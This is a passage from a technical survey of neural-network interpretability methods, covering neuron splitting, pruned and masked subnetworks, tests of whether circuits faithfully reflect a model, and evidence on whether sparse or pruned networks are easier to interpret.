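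*DUNE* works on linear layers and convolutions with 1×1 kernels, and leaves attention heads to future work. The same arithmetic should work for larger kernels, because a filter adds up its kernels' maps just as a neuron adds up its inputs. But neither this study nor Hesse and colleagues' tested AlexNet, so there is no direct comparison with the subnetworks for terriers and cylinders.

Other methods give up exactness to avoid some of these limits. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a language model's neurons without running the model on any text. They rotate a neuron's weight vector until it lines up with a small set of related words, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. They then exclude those words and repeat to find the next concept.

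After 50 rounds, the pieces together point in nearly the same direction as the original weights (cosine similarity above 0.95), but they don't add up exactly to those weights. In one layer of Llama 3.1, 71% of the pieces had a description that matched what activated the neuron, compared with 49% for features from a sparse autoencoder.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of a whole model into simple components that can span many neurons. Any combination of these components gives a set of weights that the original architecture could have, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out, whereas some replacement networks can compute things the original architecture can't. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), the leading version of the method works on a small, four-layer language model, but its components become uninterpretable in larger models.

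## Testing whether the subnetwork reflects what the network does

Unlike a split neuron, which computes exactly what the original neuron computed, a subnetwork may compute its result differently from the full network. This is because pruning changes the signals that reach every remaining unit. For example, a terrier subnetwork can give the right activation for every terrier but compute it in a different way. Faithfulness is the degree to which a subnetwork computes its result the way the full network does.

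Many papers use "faithful" in a weaker sense. Chen and colleagues, for example, count a circuit as faithful if the pruned model's performance on the task is within a small tolerance of the full model's. Two circuits that share hardly any connections can both pass this test, even though they can't both fully explain how the model does the task.

### Subnetworks that work in untrained networks

If a mask makes a network with random weights work, it can't have uncovered a computation the network was already using, because the network had learned nothing. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze small networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from about 10% (chance) to 95.3%. Training the weights instead gave 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a learned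 mask reached 65.4%, against 75.4% for trained weights in the same network.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34. Their explanation is a counting argument. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that any one subnetwork happens to work, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them works is then roughly

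$$(1-q)^S.$$

A network with 50 connections has $2^{50}$ subnetworks, or about $10^{15}$. Even if one in a trillion worked, about 1,100 would work. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, which they aren't, and Ramanujan and colleagues offer it as an intuition about infinitely wide networks. It still explains why a search over masks has so many subnetworks to choose from.

The effect also appears in translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) learned masks for a translation model with random weights. With word representations from a trained model, the masked model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one dataset.

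One might hope that these subnetworks work only because they are large. The method of Ramanujan and colleagues typically kept about half the weights. But Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, added an L0 penalty and got much smaller subnetworks from untrained networks:

| Untrained network | Weights kept | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
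|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 83.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.5% | 88% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 10% | 76% |

So a subnetwork that works with less than a tenth of the weights isn't, for that reason alone, something the network learned.

The danger is probably smaller in a trained network. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber give three reasons in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). Training tunes the network's parts to its task, which should leave fewer accidental solutions. They also train each mask on part of the original training data, so the easiest way to score well is to select the parts that already perform the task. Finally, masks on random networks had worked best on easy tasks such as MNIST. The ImageNet result weakens this last reason, but the other two still seem sound.

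Csordás and colleagues also tested this directly by applying a learned mask to only half of a network's layers and leaving the other half complete. If the masked layers had started to compute something different, the complete layers would have received signals they couldn't use, and accuracy should have collapsed. It fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network trained to add numbers, which did much worse when only its early layers were masked. A smaller version behaved like the rest. Csordás and colleagues speculate that the large network combined several alternative pathways and that the mask cut some of them in half.

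### Small circuits that misdescribed the model

Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, then learned masks over the units and obtained small circuits that people could read. In February 2026, another researcher repeated the work on three simple tasks. On two, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same loss, and on the third the result was mixed. The circuits also looked interpretable, but further tests showed that several of them misrepresented the model.

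In one task, the model completes a sentence like "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit for this with about 10 units. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit, with about 30 units, that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed fewer units, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few. Someone who saw only the second circuit's size and accuracy would have had no reason to doubt that it reflected what the model does.

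The pronoun circuit also lacked a step that the full model uses. Some units in an attention head determine which words it reads from, and others determine what it copies. In the full model, the head in this circuit reads mainly from the name. Pruning deleted all the units that control where the head reads, so it read equally from every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining copying units were active on names and nearly inactive on other words. The circuit diagram therefore omits how the full model selects the name.

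Pruning also changed what other units represented. One was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the full one. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question, so it can't have been helping the full model choose a question mark there.

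The most worrying test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him" because the pronoun refers to the first person. The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two rules give the right answer: match the gender of the first name, or pick the opposite gender to the second. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of these prompts right, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

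The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss to count. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. All 77 had the same settings and did well on the original examples, but they behaved very differently from one another on new ones.

### Layer normalisation and other ways to cheat

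Layer normalisation, an operation in most language models that rescales a vector of activations to a standard size, may be part of the explanation. Suppose 50 units each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total signal of 5, and the whole vector has a length of 10. Dividing by the length gives a signal of 0.5. A circuit that keeps only two of these units has a signal of 0.2 before division. But if pruning has also shrunk the vector to a length of 0.4, the signal after division is again 0.5, so the two units appear to contribute as much as all 50 did.

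Zhou and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by multiplying the surviving weights in each layer by the ratio of total to surviving weights. In an untrained network with six convolutional layers, this raised a learned mask's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.3% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% reached with trained weights.

One remedy is to freeze the normalisation by recording the scaling factors in the full model and reusing them in the pruned one. In the example above, the signal would then be 0.2/10 = 0.02. In the February 2026 tests, freezing led to much larger circuits at the same loss, as expected. But freezing doesn't solve the problem by itself. With frozen normalisation, circuits from the larger of two models generalised better to same-gender prompts, but circuits from the smaller one generalised worse. The researcher had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and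 condition and used them for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings may explain the difference.

A broader reply is that the problem comes from always removing everything outside the circuit at once. A method that can choose thousands of parts to remove together can pick ones that matter a lot but whose effects cancel out. The test should instead remove random subsets of those parts, or subsets picked adversarially to do as much damage as possible.

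In the neuron whose connections contribute +5, −5 and +1, keeping only the third connection preserves the original activation of 1. But removing only the first changes the activation to −4, and removing only the second changes it to 6, so both deleted connections affect the neuron. Whether to call the small subnetwork unfaithful depends on what it is for. It predicts the activation on this input but leaves out the two large signals that cancel each other.

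Supporters of this approach expect it to make frozen normalisation unnecessary. They also caution that an unrestricted adversary can break good circuits by exploiting random noise in particular inputs. They therefore make the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch. When they proposed the test, nobody had applied it to these sparse-model circuits, so it is unknown how many would pass.

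These failures are evidence against the pruning algorithm, not against training models with sparse weights, as the researcher who reported them also says. Better pruning might still find smaller circuits in sparse models than in ordinary ones. Trying to make circuits as small as possible also contributed to the failures, because it led the researcher to replace removed activations with zero instead of their average. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 units for the pronoun task.

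### What to put in place of a removed part

Deleting a kernel replaces its output with zero, which is a form of zero ablation. Mean ablation instead uses the output's average over many inputs, and corrupted-input ablation uses its value on a different, carefully chosen input. For example, Haider and colleagues pair "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19" with the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1950. The full model should complete the first sentence with a number above 50, but the second allows much lower numbers.

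Haider and colleagues argue that zero and mean ablation put the network in an abnormal state. The remaining parts may then compensate, and the search may learn a new solution, as it does in an untrained network. Corrupted-input ablation instead uses normal activations from a second input, which favor the wrong answer. To succeed, a circuit must contain the parts that distinguish the two inputs and must outweigh the misleading activations from the rest of the network.

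The choice of replacement values can change which connections a subnetwork needs. In the four-connection neuron, the connections contribute (3, 0, 0.5, 0.4) on the dog picture and (0, 3, 0.5, 0.4) on the stripes. Suppose they contribute (0, 0, 0.5, 0.4) on a picture with neither a dog nor stripes. The neuron's activation on the dog picture is 3.9 in the full network, and the table shows what it becomes when different values replace the removed contributions.

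| Connections kept | Zero | Mean of dog and stripes | Values from the stripes | Values from the picture of neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

When removed connections are set to zero, the best pair to keep is the first and third. When they are set to their values on the stripe picture instead, the second connection must be kept even though it contributes nothing on the dog picture, because removing it would add a stripe signal of 3. The third and fourth can be removed because their values are the same for both pictures. A circuit found this way therefore explains the difference between two inputs and leaves out what they share.

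An image of neither concept is the better replacement for isolating one concept in a polysemantic neuron, because it keeps the neuron's usual background activity and needs only the first connection in this example. An average over a large set of photographs would be similar if few showed dogs or stripes. Finding a good match is harder for images than for sentences, where changing one word is often enough.

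Haider and colleagues found that two GPT-2 circuits with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how closely they match the full model's predictions. On the recipient task, DiscoGP's circuit, found with zero ablation, was nearly as accurate as theirs. But the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is 0 when the two are identical, was 6.69 for DiscoGP's circuit and 0.47 for theirs. The choice of ablation could explain this gap, but so could the training objective, since Haider and colleagues' method trains directly to reduce this divergence.

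### Removing the subnetwork

The tests so far keep the subnetwork and remove the rest. The complementary test inverts the mask. If the subnetwork performs only one function, removing it should destroy that function and leave others intact.

Csordás and colleagues tried this on feedforward networks that do arithmetic with two-digit numbers. One network adds two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. The other adds or multiplies a single pair, so the two operations share inputs and outputs. The table gives accuracy in percent, and chance is about 1%.

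| Subnetwork | Alone, own task | Alone, other task | After removal, own task | After removal, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding pair 1 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 94 |
| Adding pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 21 | 92 |
| Addition | 100 | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Multiplication | 100 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

All four subnetworks look perfectly specialised when they run alone, but removing them reveals differences. The two pairs use largely independent weights, whereas removing the multiplication subnetwork also destroys most of the network's ability to add. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs.

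Redundancy can mislead in the other direction, because a network may not need much of a subnetwork that is sufficient for a task. Csordás and colleagues found a subnetwork that was sufficient for adding one pair. When they removed it from only the hidden layers and left the input and output layers complete, the network still added both pairs correctly about 90% of the time.

They also ran a version of the test on image classifiers, training one mask on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on nine, so that the second would lose any weights needed only for the missing class. Accuracy on that class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% in a ResNet-110, while other classes barely changed. With the airplane weights removed, the simple network misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three appear against blue backgrounds. The drop in accuracy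 on the missing class was roughly 30% to 40% smaller in a network trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) designed a closer test of whether a network handles two parts of one task separately. Their networks' task was to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. Lepori and colleagues used continuous sparsification to learn a subnetwork that computed only whether one shape was inside the other. They tested it on cases that depended on "inside" and on cases that depended on "touching", then removed it from the network and ran both tests on what remained. They did the same for touching, for the number of shapes, and for grammatical rules in a small language model.

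The subnetworks did significantly better on their own subtask in all 16 combinations of network and subtask. Removing them produced a significant difference between the subtasks in only 8. Each combination had at most three trained networks for images and six for language, so the tests may have missed some real effects. The results may also overstate modularity, because Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings that gave the largest difference after removal on validation data.

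Their control with untrained networks is the most useful part for anyone who works with masks. When run alone, subnetworks of a random ResNet-50 could also perform one subtask better than the other, and trained and random ResNet-50s didn't differ significantly on this measure for any of the six subtasks. Removing the subnetwork did distinguish trained from random networks for three of the six, and for all four in the language model. The control reused settings chosen for the trained networks, which gave those networks an advantage, but removal still revealed learned structure that running the subnetwork alone had missed.

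Two studies from 2026 extend the removal test in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines 75 circuits, each of which beat 100 random circuits with the same number of connections. Removing a circuit left accuracy at 0% in 69 cases and at no more than 0.44% in the other six. The circuits are clearly necessary for the task, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they are specific to it, since removing them might damage other abilities too.

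*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for backup circuits by deleting a circuit and running the same search on what remains. In all four models, the best new circuit recovered almost none of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found two very different GPT-2 circuits for a single task. The results may not conflict, because those two circuits shared 96 connections, and deleting the first circuit completely would have removed these from the second. The methods also differ, and a gradient score may miss an alternative that a learned mask can find.

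### A checklist for one neuron

The following checks apply these lessons to a single neuron, using the terrier and cylinder filter as the example. They are ordered roughly from least to most work.

1. Run the subnetwork on new images of the concept. Measure how far its activations are from the full neuron's. Include images that break coincidences in the original set, as the same-gender prompts did. If nearly all the terriers were photographed on grass, test some indoors.

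2. Run it on the other concept and on ordinary photographs. The response to cylinders should fall, and the subnetwork shouldn't start responding to things that the full neuron ignores. The random-split control belongs here too.

3. Compare it with random masks of the same size, ideally 100 or more. Shuffling the mask within each layer keeps the number of kernels per layer the same, which makes the comparison fairer. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) uses this shuffle to check that a mask has picked out particular weights. For very small subnetworks, use only random masks that leave a path to the neuron, because the others fail automatically.

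4. Run the search where it ought to fail. Repeat it on a copy of the network with random weights, then ask it to turn the real filter into a detector for something unrelated, such as teapots. If a teapot subnetwork works nearly as well at nearly the same size, the terrier subnetwork is weak evidence about the filter.

5. Repeat the search with several random starts and different samples of images. Compare how the resulting subnetworks behave on new images as well as which kernels they share. Csordás and colleagues found an average overlap (IoU) of 93% between repeated masks. In one of Lepori and colleagues' networks, overlap was above 95% in every layer for "inside" but between 13% and 52% for "number". Pruning scores have no random start, so only the images need to vary. Anani and colleagues' method of keeping the parts that recur works with any search procedure.

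6. Compare the channels inside the subnetwork with the same channels in the full network. Record their activations on the same images and look for channels that have changed sign or now prefer different images. Then mask only the early layers, and afterwards only the late ones, to see whether the two halves still work with the original network.

7. Replace the removed kernels' outputs with averages, or with values from an image of neither concept. Also put back random subsets of the removed kernels. The terrier response should stay close to the original each time.

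8. Remove the subnetwork from the full network. The terrier response should fall and the cylinder response should survive. Leave shared early kernels in place, since removing basic edge detectors would damage both. Then search the remaining network for a second terrier subnetwork.

Most of these checks have no natural pass mark, so their results have to be compared with those from the random masks and the untrained copy. A subnetwork that fails on new terriers needs no further testing. If a subnetwork predicts the activations well but its channels have changed their roles, it may still be useful for prediction, although its circuit diagram doesn't explain the filter.

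### Which risks apply to AlexNet

AlexNet has no layer normalisation, but the original 2012 version uses local response normalisation after its first two convolutional layers. This divides each activation by a term that shrinks when neighbouring channels become less active, so pruning can strengthen some of the surviving signals. In a version without this step, nothing scales them up. If a terrier subnetwork loses most of the kernels that excite the filter, the activation falls, and this can be measured as a deviation from the original. AlexNet also has no attention heads, so a circuit can't lose an attention pattern.

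The scaling problem can return if the measure ignores a shrunken response. Hamblin and colleagues scored their whole-filter circuits by correlation, which has this weakness, but their terrier and cylinder test measured deviation, which detects the shrinkage. ResNets need more care because they normally use batch normalisation, which relies on averages saved during training that no longer fit after pruning. Lepori and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using that image's own statistics, so it could amplify a weak signal much as layer normalisation does.

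A channel that loses its inhibitory kernels may still start responding to images it used to ignore, and large contributions can still cancel among the deleted kernels as easily as in a language model. These risks are more serious when the method can search more freely. A pruning score gives one ranking, so it gives only one subnetwork of each size. Anand and colleagues learned masks over almost two million weights, with an objective that didn't require preserving the original activations. Those conditions are much closer to the ones in which masks make untrained networks work, so the untrained copy and the teapot test matter most for these learned masks.

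## Whether sparser networks and subnetworks are easier to interpret

The idea that sparsity makes networks easier to understand covers three claims: that a smaller subnetwork is easier to read, that pruning a whole network makes its neurons respond to fewer concepts, and that training a network with few weights from the start has the same effect on its neurons. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the 13-kernel AlexNet circuit is small enough to draw, but extracting it didn't change what the filter responds to.

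### Early studies of pruned image classifiers

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered whether pruning might make a network easier to interpret by removing clutter, or harder by forcing it to pack its concepts more tightly. They repeatedly removed 20% of ResNet-50's remaining weights, retraining the network after each cut. They compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions labelled as colours, textures, objects and so on. They counted a unit as interpretable if its overlap (IoU) with some labelled concept was above 0.05.

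Pruning left the number of interpretable units about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. With further pruning, the number fell gradually, along with accuracy. However, this measure can't detect polysemanticity, because a unit that matches one labelled concept counts as interpretable regardless of what else it responds to.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*. Their automatic score measures how well visual similarity to a unit's most and least activating images predicts whether another image will activate it. The score had almost no correlation (0.092) with the share of weights removed. Networks with accuracy as low as 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, still scored high. For instance, a network that mostly distinguishes colours could have very predictable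 units but give useless answers.

In contrast, *Concept-Monitor* (2023) found more interpretable neurons in one layer after a network was pruned and its remaining weights were reset to their starting values. Some of these neurons responded to simple concepts such as colours. This fits the evidence that a mask alone can make a random network do something useful, but we can infer little from it about pruning a trained network without resetting its weights.

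### Vision transformers with 70% and 90% of their weights removed

These studies looked at individual units. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) also asked whether pruning simplifies the computation behind a decision. In the main experiments, Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The main pruning method, Wanda, removes weights whose size multiplied by their input activation is small. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more epochs to recover accuracy, either on the correct labels or to match the original model's outputs.

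This extra training (finetuning) changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy. Comparing this copy with the original shows the effect of finetuning, and comparing it with a pruned model shows the effect of pruning.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang extracted a class circuit, a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image belongs to that class. The model has 74,160 nodes, including its MLP hidden units and the queries, keys and values of its attention heads. Zhang used a learned mask like that of Gao and colleagues to select the nodes to keep, and set every other node to its average activation.

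Zhang trained the masks to match the model's own decisions, mistakes included, because training on the correct labels would reward a circuit for outperforming the model. Zhang also limited how much layer normalisation could amplify a weakened signal. If $s_{\text{full}}$ is the scale that a normalisation step computes in the full model and $s$ is the scale in the masked model, the masked model divides by

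$$\max(s_{\text{full}}, s).$$

Without this clamp, a few surviving units could appear to contribute as much as many did in the full model.

A circuit can also be smaller just because it reproduces its model less accurately. Zhang therefore compared circuits at equal fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree about the class, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the model predicts "alligator" for 20 of 100 images, a circuit that never predicts it agrees with the model on 80, but its kappa is 0. For each class, Zhang found the lowest kappa among the circuits of the models being compared and trimmed the other circuits until their kappa fell to that level. For the American alligator, this reduced the original model's circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

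The table shows the main results. The pruned models in it recovered by training on labels.

| | Original | Finetuned only | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average class circuit, share of nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above the original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| How well neurons separate a class | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
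| How widely neurons respond across classes | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |

To measure modularity, Zhang divided the neurons of each MLP block into groups with strong internal connections and weak connections between groups, then compared the division with what was possible with shuffled weights. Pruning clearly made the weights more modular. Most of the added structure lies in which weights are missing. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and kept the pruned positions fixed, the figure for the 70% model was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

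The class circuits, however, didn't shrink. In the models that recovered by imitation, the circuits contained 15.6% of the nodes at 70% pruning and 15.9% at 90%. The circuits of different classes didn't become more separate either, since nodes shared by at least 90% of a model's class circuits made up a slightly larger share of the average circuit after pruning.

The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Pruned models are fragile, so replacing nodes with averages may make their circuits look bigger than they need to be. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes this way, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned models kept about half, and the 90% pruned models kept almost none. In a test on 20 classes that used activations from other images instead of averages, circuits in a 90% pruned model were no longer clearly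 larger than the original's. Training the mask on all the images of the class first, instead of in a shuffled order, increased the difference in circuit size between that model and the original from 1.46 to 6.1 percentage points. But none of the settings Zhang tried clearly made circuits smaller.

For each class, Zhang took the 50 most important MLP units in the last block and measured how well each one separated that class from others, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The scores fell from 0.853 to 0.791 in the 70% model, but they fell even further in the copy finetuned without pruning, so pruning doesn't explain the drop. Compared with that copy, pruning slightly improved the scores in DeiT-III but slightly lowered them in a second vision transformer, DeiT-B.

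The last row of the table is an entropy, which is higher when a neuron responds to more classes. A value of 3.23 corresponds to responding equally to about 25 classes, and 3.80 to about 45. The pruned models' neurons were not more class-specific than the original's by either measure.

### Why counting weights misleads

Pruning would have looked much more successful if Zhang had counted weights instead of nodes. The class circuits contained about a third as many weights in the 70% models and about a ninth as many in the 90% models.

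But almost any set of nodes would show a similar reduction, even if the nodes had nothing to do with one another. If 1,000 weights feed a set of nodes, removing 70% of weights everywhere leaves about 300, or 3.3 times fewer, and removing 90% leaves about 100, or 10 times fewer. The actual reductions were slightly smaller because the circuits' share of the remaining weights rose from 22.8% in the original to 24.2% at 70% pruning and 24.9% at 90%.

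Having fewer weights makes a circuit diagram less crowded, but 15% of 74,160 nodes is still about 11,000, far too many for anyone to read. Researchers who compare circuits from networks with different numbers of weights should therefore report the fraction kept as well as the count.

### Putting the removed weights back

The size of a circuit matters only if the circuit contains what the class depends on. Zhang tested whether it does by pruning DeiT-III to 70% without recovery training, which badly damaged performance on some classes. For each class, Zhang then restored the pruned weights inside the circuit found in the original model and left the rest of the network pruned. A weight counted as inside if the nodes at both ends belonged to the circuit.

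Restoring these weights, only a few percent of those in the transformer's blocks, undid 93% of the damage, measured as the drop in each class's log-probability, summed over classes. Accuracy on the American alligator, which had fallen from 92% to 48%, returned to 92%. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42% of the damage. In a stricter comparison, Zhang matched the restored weights by layer and pruning score. Restoring weights from the class's own circuit then undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for weights outside it.

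Pruning scores computed on images of the class did better than these controls. The best one undid 65% of the damage, but a new sample of the same number of weights from the class's own circuit undid 95%. This is good evidence that a carefully trained mask can find what a decision depends on and that ranking weights individually can miss much of it. Zhang ran the test only on circuits from the original models, so it doesn't validate the circuits of pruned ones, and it doesn't show what the 11,000 nodes do.

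A method can pass this test without repairing the network by restoring weights that make it predict the class for every image. Some of the gradient scores computed on the pruned model had this effect, raising the share of other classes' images assigned to the class by 60 to 88 percentage points. Zhang didn't count these cases as repairs.

### Training with few weights from the start

Pruning removes weights from a network that was trained with all of them. Gao and colleagues instead trained language models to work with few weights. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights still received gradients, so they could become nonzero again. Because each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the model has less scope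 to spread one concept over many channels.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges (nonzero weights) at the same task loss. Part of this difference may have the same cause as in the pruned vision transformers. Circuits that people can read in full are better evidence of simplicity.

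One of these circuits closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and likewise for double quotes. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds positively to both kinds of opening quote, so it marks where the string began. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
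3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across the whole training set. Circuits for harder tasks also contained polysemantic nodes, though these were less polysemantic than nodes in dense models. Tests published in February 2026 showed that small circuits in similar models can be inaccurate descriptions of the full model.

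Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quote. This approach could eventually help explain existing models, but the experiments are preliminary.

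### Concepts and single weights in sparse models

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) looked for concept-specific neurons in an eight-layer sparse code model released by OpenAI. The study covers 106 Python concepts: 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as `print` and `list`. A neuron that responds to a `break` statement may be responding only to the word "break", so Wilam also used code in which the word appears in a comment, a string or a variable name. Wilam counted a neuron as concept-only if it was consistently active for the statement but not for the word alone.

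In one layer at a strict activation threshold, 10 of only 16 neurons (62.5%) were concept-only for a group of six simple statements. The average shares across the nine combinations of settings were much lower, at 1.6% to 9.9% for syntax and 0.3% to 2.4% for built-in objects.

Even a concept-only neuron may be polysemantic, since the test excludes only the bare keyword. The six statements were grouped because their sets of concept-only neurons were similar, which suggests that some neurons respond to several of them. Wilam didn't remove any neurons to see whether they mattered, and didn't run the same test on a dense model. The study therefore can't show that sparse training made the neurons more specific.

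In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) compared sparse and dense models one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight in a model trained on children's stories affected predictions near words such as "called" and "shouted".

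To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is right, this should undo most of the damage from removing the weight everywhere, while keeping it only in the other places should undo little. A weight passed if its rule met both conditions on average over ten new text samples. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
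|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

This is the clearest evidence that sparse training makes individual parts easier to describe, because the two story models have the same architecture and differ in sparsity. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, though, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases. The first column shows how much a measure can overstate a network's interpretability when it isn't checked on new data. Pythia-70m seemed to have a fair number of interpretable weights until the rules were tested on text that the language model hadn't seen.

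### Sparse factors of an ordinary model

Training a sparse model from scratch may not be necessary. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with an ordinary model and approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method looks for the factors that solve

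$$\min_{A,B} \; \mathbb{E}\,\| hW - hAB \|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K,$$

where $h$ is a vector of the matrix's inputs on sample text and $K$ is the number of nonzero entries allowed. Unlike the subunits of *DUNE*, these units only approximate the original computation.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time with sparse factors in GPT-2 and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They compared the resulting circuits with those from two methods that train a replacement for the matrix or for its layer. When the replacements were matched on how well the whole model predicted text, the sparse factors gave circuits with fewer edges. Keeping these smaller circuits preserved the behaviour as well as keeping the others did, and removing them damaged it as much.

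As a control, Yan and colleagues factorised the GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense factors. These needed more edges, so the advantage comes from the sparse connections rather than from factorising itself. But the control was bound to need many edges, since each of its units connects to nearly every input and output. They also report circuits with fewer units than those of the trained replacements, which matters more because sparse connections don't automatically reduce the number of units.

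Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 and retrained only the nonzero entries. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights. Retraining took 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch took 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of comparable size. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch did almost no harm to performance, so those circuits weren't necessary for the tasks. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each of their units has a single meaning.

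Their results and Zhang's can both be right, because pruning keeps the original units and removes some of their connections, whereas factorisation creates new units. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity in a way that later pruning can't. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this, but Zhang hasn't done so.

### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

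Some circuits are small even in a dense model's original neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated nearly all of that preference. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

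Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP layer's outputs, which mix the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better gradient score closed the remaining gap.

The neurons may still have more than one meaning each. The sentences follow a few templates, so a neuron that also responds to chemistry, for example, would show only its grammatical role. A small circuit for a narrow task can consist entirely of polysemantic neurons.

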